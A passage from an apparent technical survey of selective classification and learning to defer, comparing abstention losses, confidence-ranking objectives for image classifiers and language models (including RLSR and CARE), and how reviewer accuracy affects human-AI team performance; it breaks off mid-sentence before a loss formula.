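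Deep Gamblers (2019) adds one more class, "abstain", to the network's ordinary classes. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe its loss, which for a single image amounts to

$$-\log\left(p_y+\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. Probability on the abstain class counts towards the right answer, but at a discount set by the constant $o$. Wu and colleagues used $o=4.6$ on CIFAR-100, so a probability of 0.46 on abstaining counted as 0.10. On an image the network can't identify, this hedge is better than putting everything on a class that is probably wrong. On an easy image it only wastes probability. After training, the system defers the images with the highest probability of abstaining.

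The discount is the same for every image throughout training. Self-adaptive training (2020) uses the network's own record to decide which images are hard. It trains on the given labels at first. Then it keeps a target $t$ for each image, which starts at 1 for the labelled class and moves a little towards the network's current prediction at every update. The loss is

$$-t_y\log p_y-(1-t_y)\log p_{\text{abstain}}$$

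Suppose that each update keeps 90% of the old target, and that the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.2. After ten updates, the target is 0.48, and slightly more than half of the loss rewards abstaining. Lowering the target also reduces the influence of wrong labels, since the network seldom gives them a high probability.

Entropy minimisation can be added to these losses. It penalises spreading probability over many classes, which pushes the network towards definite predictions. Its weight can be very small, such as 0.001 in the CIFAR-100 experiments.

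Wu and colleagues left the output layer alone and changed the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it. Their method uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some pairs of images similar features and other pairs different ones. For a photograph of a melanoma, the similar images are those that the network correctly labels "melanoma". The different ones are those that it wrongly labels "melanoma", such as a benign mole. With features $z$ scaled to length 1, the loss is

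$$-\frac{\text{confidence}}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/0.1}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/0.1}+\sum_{n\in Q}e^{z\cdot z_n/0.1}}$$

where $P$ holds the correctly labelled images and $Q$ the wrongly labelled ones. The loss is large when the photograph looks more like the network's mistakes than like its successes, and the factor in front concentrates it on confident predictions. Removing that factor raised selective risk at all 13 coverages on CIFAR-100, significantly so at five of them.

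A batch of 64 images from 100 classes contains hardly any mistakes of the kind the method needs, so the method keeps queues of 3,000 correct and 3,000 wrong examples from earlier batches, with features computed by a slowly changing copy of the network. Small batches also contain few mistakes for the AUCOC loss to use, and a queue of past confidences might help there too.

### Whether the abstention output is worth using

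Predictions from a network with an abstain class can be ranked by either the probability of abstaining or the highest ordinary class probability. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that the highest class probability usually works better, even though the abstain probability was trained for this purpose.

In their own CIFAR-100 results at 80% coverage, switching from the abstention output to the highest class probability also lowered selective risk, from 17.20% to 16.89% for Deep Gamblers and from 16.84% to 16.64% for self-adaptive training. Among the exceptions was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the network sorted into two classes. At 20% coverage, Deep Gamblers had a risk of 1.10% with the abstention output and 1.65% with the highest class probability. The extra output may be easier to learn with only two classes.

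When both were ranked by class probability, the network trained with self-adaptive training also beat an ordinary network, whose risk was 17.09%. So the special loss improved the network, but the improvement was in the ordinary class probabilities. This is encouraging for the AUCOC loss, which has no abstention output and changes only those probabilities.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out that scores based on the softmax, such as the highest class probability, are sensitive to the scale of the logits. It proposes two scores based on margins in the raw logits instead. Temperature scaling can reorder examples ranked by softmax confidence, but not examples ranked by the gap between their top two logits.

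The next table gives selective risk on CIFAR-100 for each training method, with predictions ranked by the highest class probability throughout.

| Coverage | Ordinary training | AUCOC loss | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive | Self-adaptive with entropy term | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21.86% | 21.33% | 21.72% | 21.59% | 21.52% | 20.97% |
| 70% | 12.28% | 11.47% | 12.05% | 11.83% | 11.94% | 11.23% |
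| 50% | 4.36% | 4.21% | 4.40% | 4.10% | 4.08% | 3.95% |
| 30% | 1.29% | 1.69% | 1.68% | 0.96% | 1.05% | 1.26% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 0.88% | 0.74% | 0.42% | 0.48% | 0.36% |

At every measured coverage from 60% up except 85%, the AUCOC loss beat all the methods here apart from the contrastive one, although the others were designed for selective classification and it was not. It came last at 30% and 10%. Wu and colleagues left out SelectiveNet because earlier work had shown that other methods were better and because it needs retraining for each coverage.

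The contrastive method was also the most accurate, so part of its advantage may come from accuracy rather than ranking. Wu and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by stopping their training early, when the network's error rate was 27.31%, close to the 27.27% of self-adaptive training with the entropy term. The contrastive network still had lower selective risk at every coverage from 20% to 80%, with 5.33% against 5.57% at 50% coverage. This is better evidence of improved ranking than there is for the AUCOC loss on any large dataset.

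### A wider comparison

Results on a few image datasets may not hold elsewhere. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets (20 image and 24 tabular) at seven coverages from 70% to 99%. The methods included softmax response, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, but not the AUCOC loss or the contrastive method.

An ensemble of ten networks, which ranked inputs by the average of the networks' highest class probabilities, came first at every coverage. A single ordinary network with softmax response was close behind. On datasets with more than two classes, the ensemble's error rate at 70% coverage was 11.7% of the rate for always guessing the most common class, and the single network's was 12.7%. Deep Gamblers was among the two worst methods on two-class data. At each coverage, though, at least nine methods did not differ significantly from the ensemble.

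These findings are compatible with the significant differences that Wu and colleagues reported, because the two tests measure different things. Wu's team retrained each network five times and tested whether one method reliably beats another on the same dataset. The benchmark tested whether one method reliably outranks another across many datasets. A method can pass the first test on CIFAR-100 and fail the second, and the second matters more to someone with a new dataset.

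Pugnana and colleagues trained each method in their benchmark once per dataset and resampled only the test images, so their results do not show how much retraining would change the ranking of the methods. They also stopped at 70% coverage, which leaves out the range where the AUCOC loss fell behind. Even with these limits, the benchmark implies that a new loss has to beat softmax response on many datasets to show that special training is worthwhile. It should also beat an ensemble, which takes about ten times as much compute to train but needs no new theory.

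### How far each method is from the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot's October 2025 analysis helps explain why so many methods perform similarly. At each coverage, they measure the gap between a model's selective accuracy and that of a perfect ranking of the same predictions. Excess AURC is the area of this gap over all coverages.

The VGG16 network trained with the AUCOC loss labelled 7,325 of the 10,000 test images correctly. At 80% coverage it kept 8,000 labels, so at least 675 of them had to be wrong, for a minimum selective risk of 8.44%. Its actual risk was 16.21%, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. For the ordinary network, the minimum was 719 errors and the gap was 8.1 points. The AUCOC loss removed 70 errors at this coverage, 44 through higher accuracy and only about 26 through better ranking. The contrastive network's gap was 7.9 points, so its lower risk at 80% coverage also came from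 accuracy.

At 20% coverage, a perfect ranking would leave no errors for any of these networks, so their selective risk is entirely the gap between their ranking and a perfect one. The AUCOC loss widened this gap from 0.78 to 1.26 points. Accuracy therefore matters most at coverages above the model's accuracy, where even a perfect ranking would leave some errors, while ranking matters more at lower coverages.

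Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: labels that the image does not determine, a model too simple for the task, bad ranking, too few test cases, and practical problems such as incomplete training or a change in the data. Each needs a different remedy. Repeated labelling helps with the first and a larger network with the second. A ranking loss addresses the third directly, but it can't help with images on which experts disagree.

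Their formula is less reliable than this list. It bounds the gap by the sum of the error terms. As printed, the term for a model that is too simple is the average distance between the model's chance of being right and the true probability of class 1. That distance is zero for a model that always answers class 1, even when that answer is usually wrong. For example, if every lesion has a 30% chance of being malignant and a model calls them all malignant, the ideal selective accuracy at 30% coverage is 100% and the actual one is 30%. The gap is 70 points, but the printed terms add up to only 30 in a large sample. The bound holds if the term instead measures how much less likely the model's label is to be right than the most likely label, which is 40 points here. Even then, the sum is an upper limit and can count the same error twice, so it does not show what share of a gap each source causes.

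### Choosing an objective

If the clinic's staffing fixes the coverage, selective risk at that coverage is the figure to compare, and an ordinary network or ensemble with softmax response is the first method to try. SelectiveNet optimises this figure directly, but the 44-dataset benchmark gives weaker evidence than the original SelectiveNet paper that it beats softmax response. The AUCOC loss is also worth trying at high coverage, mostly because it may raise accuracy.

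The area suits a developer who doesn't know the coverage, for example because the same program will go to hospitals with different numbers of specialists, or because the number of cases changes from day to day. If the coverage will vary only between 70% and 90%, the full area includes many irrelevant deferral rates, so the developer could restrict the sum in the AUCOC loss to deferral rates from 10% to 30%. This is an easy change to the code, but neither Sangalli and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tried it.

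Some users instead have a limit on errors and want the highest coverage that stays within it. They can't know that coverage until they have trained the network. A strict limit leads to low coverage, where the AUCOC loss did badly. On CIFAR-100, with an error limit of 1%, the ordinary VGG16 network could have classified about 24% of the images without deferring, and the network trained with the AUCOC loss only about 13%. With a limit of 10%, the AUCOC network could have classified slightly more, about 66% against 65%.

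Accuracy can be the wrong measure when one class is rare. On seven such datasets, Pugnana and colleagues found that for 11 of the 18 methods, the rarer class's share of the accepted cases at 70% coverage was less than half its share of all cases. A clinic may be glad to have most melanomas go to a dermatologist, but a bank might not want its staff to see mainly bad loan applicants, because the staff could start to treat a referral as a sign of a bad applicant.

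Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, propose a different objective for credit scoring, where a lender cares about how applicants rank. They maximise the chance that, among the accepted cases, a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, subject to a minimum coverage. Their method abstains when an existing classifier's score falls between two bounds. In the benchmark, this method and a variant of it were the only ones that kept the rarer class at about its original share.

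## Training on confidence ranks, in image classifiers and language models

A simpler method trains on the same area without the kernels of the AUCOC loss. AURC weights errors by rank alone, so a program can sort each batch by confidence, look up the weight for each rank, and multiply each case's loss by its weight. Researchers have used this idea to learn confidence scores, to fine-tune image classifiers and, in 2026, to train language models.

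### Learning a score for a fixed classifier

Franc and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and learned only the order in which it should defer cases. They considered AURC hard to optimise because of the sorting, so they replaced it with a quantity called SELE, short for "selective classifier learning":

$$\mathrm{SELE}=\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac rN\,\ell_r$$

As before, $r$ is a case's rank, counted up from the least confident, and $\ell_r$ is 1 for an error. When each prediction is either right or wrong and no confidences are tied, SELE equals AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed later.

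AURC is never less than SELE, but it can exceed twice SELE, although Franc and colleagues state that it always lies between the two. For example, if the only error among five images is the most confident prediction, AURC is 0.457 and twice SELE is 0.40. The upper limit holds when selective risk never falls as coverage grows, which is roughly what happens with a reasonable confidence score.

SELE still changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth version. If $u_i$ is the uncertainty score of case $i$, the surrogate loss is

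$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j \ell_i\,\log\left(1+e^{u_j-u_i}\right)$$

The loss compares every error with every case in the batch and sums the results. If an error has an uncertainty score of 1 and a correct prediction has a score of 3, the pair adds 2.13 to the sum. If the scores are swapped, it adds only 0.13. Training therefore raises the uncertainty of errors above that of correct predictions.

The test used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 11 datasets. The learned score had a lower AURC than the highest class probability on nine of them, but did much worse on handwritten digits, at 0.0155 against 0.0069. Overall, the learned score ranked cases better than a score trained to predict each case's loss directly. The comparison with class probabilities favours the learned scores, because they had a second set of labelled examples, usually as large as the one that trained the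 classifier. Retraining the classifier on both sets might have improved the class probabilities too.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newer method that is also applied after training. *Ensemble selective classification* (Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) learns to combine several existing confidence scores into one with a low AURC.

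### Weighting the classifier's own loss

Zhou and colleagues argued that AURC needs no substitute, because sorting a batch takes little compute. Besides the harmonic-number weights, they derived a simpler version, $-\ln\left(1-\frac{r}{N+1}\right)$. For five images, it gives the most confident one a weight of 1.79 instead of 2.28. Its weights average slightly less than 1, but the gap shrinks toward zero as batches grow.

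They proved that both estimates of AURC approach the true value at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$ or faster. At exactly that rate, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 cuts the typical error by about 43%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. The result applies to a fixed network, so it does not guarantee that training on batches will lead to the lowest AURC.

Training multiplies each image's cross-entropy by its rank weight. It treats the weights as constants, so the gradient comes only from the cross-entropy. The loss pushes a confident mistake strongly towards its true class, which lowers the model's confidence in the wrong one. Unlike the AUCOC loss, the weighted loss has no separate term that moves a case up or down relative to its neighbours in the confidence ranking.

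Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned six kinds of network for 30 epochs in batches of 128. On CIFAR-100, the weighted loss gave a lower AURC than plain cross-entropy for all six, but the gains were small. AURC fell from 0.0623 to 0.0601 for ResNet-50, for example, and from 0.1079 to 0.1056 for VGG16. SELE weights gave almost the same results, even though Zhou and colleagues showed that SELE is a poor estimate of AURC. For five networks, AURC differed by less than 0.0005 between the two weightings, and for the sixth the results varied too much between runs to compare. The very large weights at the top of the ranking therefore seem to add little.

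The CIFAR-10 gains look larger, at 5 to 13%, but the published areas seem too high. ResNet-50 has an AURC of 0.083 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. Networks of this kind usually misclassify about 6% of CIFAR-10, so even a random ranking would give about 0.06. The published areas may average cross-entropy instead of counting errors. If so, they don't measure how many mistakes a reviewer would be spared.

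### Ignoring the order of the most confident cases

Most of the same team later took a different view of the top of the ranking. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, argue that the order of very confident cases usually means little, although AURC gives it extreme weight. Their loss varies the weights only below a chosen confidence $\tau$. If $G(s)$ is the share of cases with confidence no higher than $s$, the weight is

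$$\beta(s)=-\frac{\ln\bigl(1-G(\min(s,\tau))\bigr)}{G(\tau)}$$

If a fifth of the cases fall below $\tau$, the weight rises from 0 for the least confident case to 1.12 at $\tau$ and stays at 1.12 above it, whereas the AURC weight keeps growing. The new weights correspond to averaging selective risk only over coverages from 80% to 100%, so this loss would suit a clinic that never plans to defer more than a fifth of its cases. But $\tau$ is a confidence value, so the share of cases below it can change during training.

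The program estimates $G$ by counting how many confidences fall into each of $M$ bins and joining the counts with smooth steps. This takes about $NM$ operations and no sorting, whereas the kernels in the AUCOC loss take about $N^2$ operations. The smooth steps let gradients pass through the weights.

The 2026 experiments measured calibration and accuracy, so they do not show whether the loss improves deferral. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, expected calibration error was 7.2% with cross-entropy, 8.4% with full AURC weights and 2.4% with the new loss. But on CIFAR-10, the new loss gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy for all four networks, by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. Full AURC weights gave lower accuracy in eight of ten comparisons over three datasets. Sangalli and colleagues had also found a weighted cross-entropy of this kind unsatisfactory when training from scratch. These results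 suggest that rank weights, if used at all, should be used to fine-tune a network that is already good.

### Ranking the answers of a language model

A language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. In reinforcement learning, a training program collects several attempts, gives each one a score called a reward, and adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. For maths and code, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

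Confidence is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. The probability of a long answer depends on its wording, and after a chain of reasoning the model may assign its final answer a probability close to 1 simply because the reasoning led there. Luo and colleagues therefore have the model state its confidence. It writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1.

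Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), rewards the model for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Each training step takes 48 questions and samples 32 answers to each. The program sorts all 1,536 answers by stated confidence and gives each one its AURC weight. The reward is the weight if the answer is right and minus the weight if it is wrong.

Luo and colleagues compare this with the usual correctness reward and with a calibration reward from earlier work, called RLCR. RLCR subtracts from the correctness reward the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The next table shows all three rewards for a pool of four answers, two to each of two questions.

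| Question | Stated confidence | Result | Rank weight | Correctness reward | Calibration reward | RLSR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | right | 2.083 | 1 | 0.998 | +2.083 |
| Q | 0.80 | wrong | 1.083 | 0 | −0.640 | −1.083 |
| P | 0.60 | right | 0.583 | 1 | 0.840 | +0.583 |
| Q | 0.40 | wrong | 0.250 | 0 | −0.160 | −0.250 |

The training algorithm, GRPO, then subtracts the average reward for the same question. For question P, the RLSR average is 1.333, so the confident answer gets +0.75 and the hesitant one −0.75. For question Q, the confident mistake gets −0.42 and the hesitant one +0.42. The model therefore learns to state more confidence on P and less on Q. Correctness rewards provide no training signal here, because both answers to each question have the same reward.

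The average RLSR reward over the pool is always 1 − 2 × AURC, which is 0.333 in this example. Minus AURC alone would have the same optimum, but it would give every right answer a reward of zero, whatever its confidence. Luo and colleagues found that the RLSR reward separated the confidences of right and wrong answers more widely.

Under this reward, an answer with probability $p$ of being right and rank weight $w$ receives $w(2p-1)$ on average, so a higher rank increases the expected reward whenever $p$ is above one half. The model therefore gains by stating the highest possible confidence both for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and for one with a 95% chance, although a reviewer would want the second ranked higher. This happens because moving one answer up pushes others down, and the reward for the first answer does not include the effect on the others. The AUCOC gradient accounts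 for this effect by comparing each case with its neighbours. With the calibration reward, the best confidence to state is $p$ itself, which would also give the best order if the model could estimate $p$ accurately.

### What RLSR achieved

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotPotQA. HotPotQA questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs, and the modified version removes some or all of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The in-domain figures below are averages of the results on the modified and original versions. The last column shows the average across six other benchmarks covering maths, science, common sense and trivia.

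| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AURC on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 |
| Correctness rewards | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
| Calibration rewards | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

RLSR has the lowest AURC, but its stated confidence is a much less reliable probability than that of models trained with calibration rewards. The three trained models have similar accuracy when they answer everything, so the gain comes mostly from better ranking of answers by confidence. With the AUCOC loss on images, much of the gain came from higher accuracy.

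On questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, the model trained with correctness rewards stated an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong. The model trained with calibration rewards averaged 0.45 and 0.39. It had learned roughly how often it was right, but little about which answers were right. The model trained with RLSR had the largest gap, averaging 0.89 when right and 0.52 when wrong.

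Most of RLSR's in-domain advantage over calibration rewards comes from the questions with missing paragraphs, where AURC was 0.44 with RLSR and 0.55 with calibration rewards. On the original questions, AURC was 0.44 with RLSR and 0.46 with calibration rewards. RLSR may have taught the model mainly to notice when the evidence was incomplete.

The gains were smaller after training on maths problems. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, AURC was 0.24 with RLSR, 0.26 with calibration rewards and 0.28 with correctness rewards. On MATH-500, one of the three, RLSR was worse than calibration rewards, at 0.36 against 0.33. After HotPotQA training, the methods ranked in the same order for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, as for Qwen, with an AURC of 0.41 for RLSR, 0.43 for calibration rewards and 0.46 for correctness rewards.

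The main results use the model's most likely answer each time. Luo and colleagues also repeated the HotPotQA comparison five times, sampling answers with some randomness. The in-domain gap between RLSR and calibration rewards shrank from 0.07 to 0.03 but stayed larger than the spread between repeats. The repeats seem to vary only the sampled answers, so they give little evidence of how much a new training run would change the result.

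Switching the confidence score to self-consistency made more difference than the RLSR reward. Self-consistency means asking the model the same question several times and using the share of matching answers as confidence. With eight answers per question, the model trained on correctness alone had an AURC of 0.37 on HotPotQA and 0.38 on the other benchmarks, both better than RLSR with stated confidence. Training RLSR on self-consistency improved these figures only slightly, to 0.35 and 0.37. The main advantage of RLSR with stated confidence is therefore that it needs one answer per question instead of eight. Similarly, an ensemble of ordinary networks was hard to beat in image classification.

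### Batch size and noisy ranks

RLSR ranks each answer only within its pool, so a smaller pool makes the rewards noisier. Luo and colleagues varied both the number of questions and the number of answers per question:

| Questions per step | Answers per question | Pool | AURC on HotPotQA | AURC on other maths | AURC on other non-maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 32 | 1,536 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
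| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 32 | 512 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 48 | 16 | 768 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Halving the number of answers per question halves the computation needed to generate them, and it raised AURC on HotPotQA by only 0.02 or 0.03. The large changes are in maths, which the model did not see in this training. Luo and colleagues suggest that fewer questions per step mean more updates, which could make the model forget its maths. Neither this nor ranking noise explains the whole pattern. With 32 questions per step, the number of updates is the same for both group sizes, yet the smaller pool did better on maths, at 0.39 against 0.49. Differences between training runs could explain part of this.

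### The medical test

Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models got 57 to 59% right when they answered everything. Luo and colleagues wanted 75% accuracy on the questions each model kept, so for each one they chose the lowest threshold that met this target on 1,272 validation questions, then applied it to 1,273 test questions.

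The model trained with correctness rewards could not reach the target. Even among answers it gave a confidence of 1.0, only 66.6% were right on the validation questions. Temperature scaling narrowed its confidences to between 0.38 and 0.62 but did not change their order, so the result stayed the same.

RLSR met the target on the test questions with 78.9% accuracy, but at a coverage of only 3.0%. It answered 38 questions, 30 of them correctly, and would send the other 1,235 to a doctor. With so few answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 89%. The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% of the questions and got 72.2% of those right (13 of 18). One more right answer would have put it above the target too. Both models answered so few questions that the test does not establish which is more reliable.

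The RLSR threshold was 1.0, the highest confidence the model can state, so a clinic that wanted 90% accuracy couldn't raise it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a better area under the curve doesn't guarantee useful coverage at any particular risk. They expect a stronger language model to cover more cases, and the models they tested were small and had no medical training.

RLSR also needs a way to check each answer automatically during training. A program can compare an answer with HotPotQA's short reference answers or compare two mathematical expressions, but neither method works for a discharge letter or a long conversation. The choice of checker also affects evaluation results. On four of the benchmarks, another language model judged the answers. RLSR's lead over calibration rewards was 0.04 with one judge and 0.01 with another.

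### Rewarding coverage at a chosen risk

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trains directly for the coverage a user can get at a given risk. Its method, CARE, also pools answers to different questions. For an error limit such as 5%, CARE finds the confidence threshold that keeps the most answers while staying within the limit. An answer with stated confidence $c$ then gets a reward of size $|c-t|^k$, where $t$ is the threshold and $k$ is a setting. The reward is positive for right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and negative otherwise. With $t=0.5$ and $k=2$, a right answer earns 0.04 at confidence 0.7 and loses 0.04 at confidence 0.3. CARE combines several error limits, so the same confidence can earn a reward under one limit and a penalty under another.

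Like the RLSR reward, this one favours the highest confidence for any answer more likely right than wrong. To counter this, CARE adds one reward for spreading confidences out and another for avoiding repeated values. Language models tend to state round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. If a large group of answers shares the highest confidence and 10% of them are wrong, no threshold can achieve a risk of 5%.

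Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the same kind of maths problems for training as Luo and colleagues, and the same three maths benchmarks for testing. The table also includes a separate classifier that judges the answers of a model trained on correctness alone.

| Method | AURC, maths | Coverage at 5% risk, maths | AURC, other subjects | Coverage at 5% risk, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSR | 0.217 | 0.0% | 0.510 | 0.0% |
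| Calibration rewards | 0.193 | 0.8% | 0.387 | 4.9% |
| Correctness rewards and separate classifier | 0.128 | 33.6% | 0.452 | 1.5% |
| CARE | 0.125 | 42.4% | 0.377 | 15.9% |

Here RLSR did worse than calibration rewards, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found. Each team got better results with its own method, and may not have run the other's at its best settings. Until another group compares them, it is uncertain whether RLSR is better than calibration rewards. The separate classifier came close to CARE on maths, which again shows how well ordinary training can do with a good confidence score added afterwards. It did much worse than CARE on other subjects.

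### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Some researchers reward the model for abstaining instead of asking it for a confidence, which makes it hard to control how often the model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, while further increases had little effect or moved coverage up or down. A user who needs a particular deferral rate would find it easier to adjust a confidence threshold.

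Another approach builds the required confidence into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's risk-coverage curve was much like the one from training with calibration rewards, but the model could operate at lower coverage and lower risk. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build selective prediction into fine-tuning and report better abstention than standard baselines on trivia, common-sense and medical questions.

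Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training the answering model with training a separate selector. They used Qwen3-14B and put the required confidence $\tau$ in the prompt. A right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and "I don't know" zero, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above $\tau$. This is Chow's rule written as a reward. At $\tau=0.85$, one wrong answer cancels the gain from between five and six right ones.

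Four versions of reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, but the experiments were small. Each run used about 12,000 sampled answers, compared with 640,000 in Luo and colleagues' HotPotQA training. The selector, a small set of additional weights trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs, did better. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% selective risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated version of the model's own judgement of its answers.

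On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector also scored higher than the model's own judgement. But the selector's average score was below zero, so a system that answered none of the questions would have done better.

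## Training objectives that model the reviewer's errors

Selective accuracy describes only the cases the model keeps. A clinic's results also depend on what its dermatologist does with the others:

$$\text{team accuracy}=\text{coverage}\times\text{selective accuracy}+\text{deferral rate}\times\text{reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases}$$

Suppose again that a program labels 1,000 lesions, keeps the 800 with confidence of at least 0.80, and gets 95% of those right. If the dermatologist is right about 90% of the other 200, the team labels 760 + 180 = 940 lesions correctly, or 94%. If the deferred lesions are hard for people too, and the dermatologist is right about only 75% of them, team accuracy is 91%. The COC curve is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the reviewer's answers.

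A clinic that chose its threshold from the curve alone could therefore choose badly. In this example, raising the threshold to 0.90 doubles the number of referrals and lifts selective accuracy to 98%:

| Threshold | Lesions deferred | Selective accuracy | Team accuracy, reviewer 90% right | Team accuracy, reviewer 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 95% | 94.0% | 91.0% |
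| 0.90 | 400 | 98% | 94.8% | 88.8% |

The program labeled 86% of the 200 extra lesions correctly. Passing them to a reviewer who is right 75% of the time loses 22 correct labels.

Deferred cases tend to be harder for people. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 crowdworkers' labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Across all images, a randomly drawn label was right 95.2% of the time. Based on their published averages, accuracy was about 93% on the images their method deferred and 91% on those a baseline deferred.

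### When to defer

For one lesion, let $p$ be the true probability of its most likely class and $a$ the chance that the reviewer labels it correctly. The expected number of errors is $1-p$ if the program keeps the lesion and $1-a$ if it defers. As long as the reviewer has time for every referral, the decision on one lesion doesn't affect any other, so the team makes the fewest errors if the program defers whenever $a>p$. If the team counts a review as equal to $c$ errors, the program should defer when $a-c>p$. A clinic with a fixed number of reviews can rank its cases by $a-p$ and defer those at the top, where each review prevents the most errors.

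If the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, $a$ is a constant and the rule becomes a confidence threshold. For a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the best threshold is 0.90. Ranking cases by $a-p$ then gives the same order as ranking them from least to most confident. AUCOC-style training fits this situation best, because the clinic needs only an accurate model whose confidence ranks cases well.

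Even here, AUCOC is not the average team accuracy. The share of cases that the model keeps and gets right is coverage minus generalised risk, the quantity behind AUGRC. Averaging team accuracy over all deferral rates therefore gives

$$\frac{1+a}{2}-\mathrm{AUGRC}$$

If the reviewer's error rate is constant, the area that Traub and colleagues proposed measures the team's average performance exactly, while AUCOC gives extra weight to confident mistakes.

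A threshold can also be optimal when the reviewer struggles with the same cases as the model. Suppose the reviewer is right about 92% of lesions where the model's confidence is 0.95 and 75% of those where it is 0.50, and that the reviewer's accuracy changes linearly in between. If the model's confidences are accurate, the reviewer is more accurate than the model below a confidence of about 0.90 and less accurate above it. Deferring only the lesions below that threshold therefore still assigns each one to whichever is more accurate at that confidence.

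A threshold on the model's confidence fails if the model is equally confident about two lesions but the dermatologist is much better at diagnosing one of them, because the threshold must defer both or neither.

### The most accurate model and the best team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who sees the model's recommendation and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving a case takes effort worth $\lambda$. If the person is right with constant probability $a$ and trusts the model's confidence, accepting pays off when confidence is at least

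$$a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

With a perfect reviewer, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, this threshold is 0.75. Raising the cost of a mistake to 5 raises it to 0.92.

The model's accuracy matters only on the cases where the person accepts its answer. Suppose the team earns one point for each correct answer the person accepts and half a point for each case the person reviews. Out of 100 cases, one model is right on all 50 that the person accepts and on 35 of the other 50. Its accuracy is 85%, and the team earns 50 + 25 = 75 points. Another model is right on all 70 accepted cases but on only 12 of the other 30. Its accuracy is 82%, but the team earns 70 + 15 = 85 points because the person reviews 20 fewer cases.

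Bansal and colleagues tried to produce such models by retraining on a formula for expected team utility. They tested two kinds of model on each of six datasets, two synthetic and four real. The formula's value rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the payoff the team would actually have earned fell in nine, including all eight on real data. For a linear model that predicted deaths in hospital, the payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

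Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the loss and the measure of success. A likely cause is that their formula scores an accepted case by the model's probability for the true class, instead of by whether the recommendation is right. If a two-class model is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.80, accepting its recommendations in those cases gives an average payoff of 0.60 per case, more than the 0.50 from having the reviewer solve them. Under the formula, the payoff from accepting is only 0.36. Solving therefore scores higher than accepting whenever calibrated confidence is below about 0.85, although the best threshold is 0.75. On a credit-risk dataset, the retrained linear model became uncertain about everything, and the actual payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.500.

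A search for the linear model with the highest actual payoff avoided this problem. On versions of the datasets with two features, it improved the test payoff by 0.034 and 0.068 on the synthetic data, and by 0.005 and 0.007 on two of the real datasets. It did slightly worse on the other two real datasets, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Their argument is correct in principle, but the benefit on real data was small, and the experiments used simulated people.

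### Adding an output for deferral

Bansal's threshold needs only the reviewer's average accuracy. To use differences between cases, Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the classes in the network's softmax. If $y$ is the true class and $m$ is the reviewer's answer, the loss for one image is

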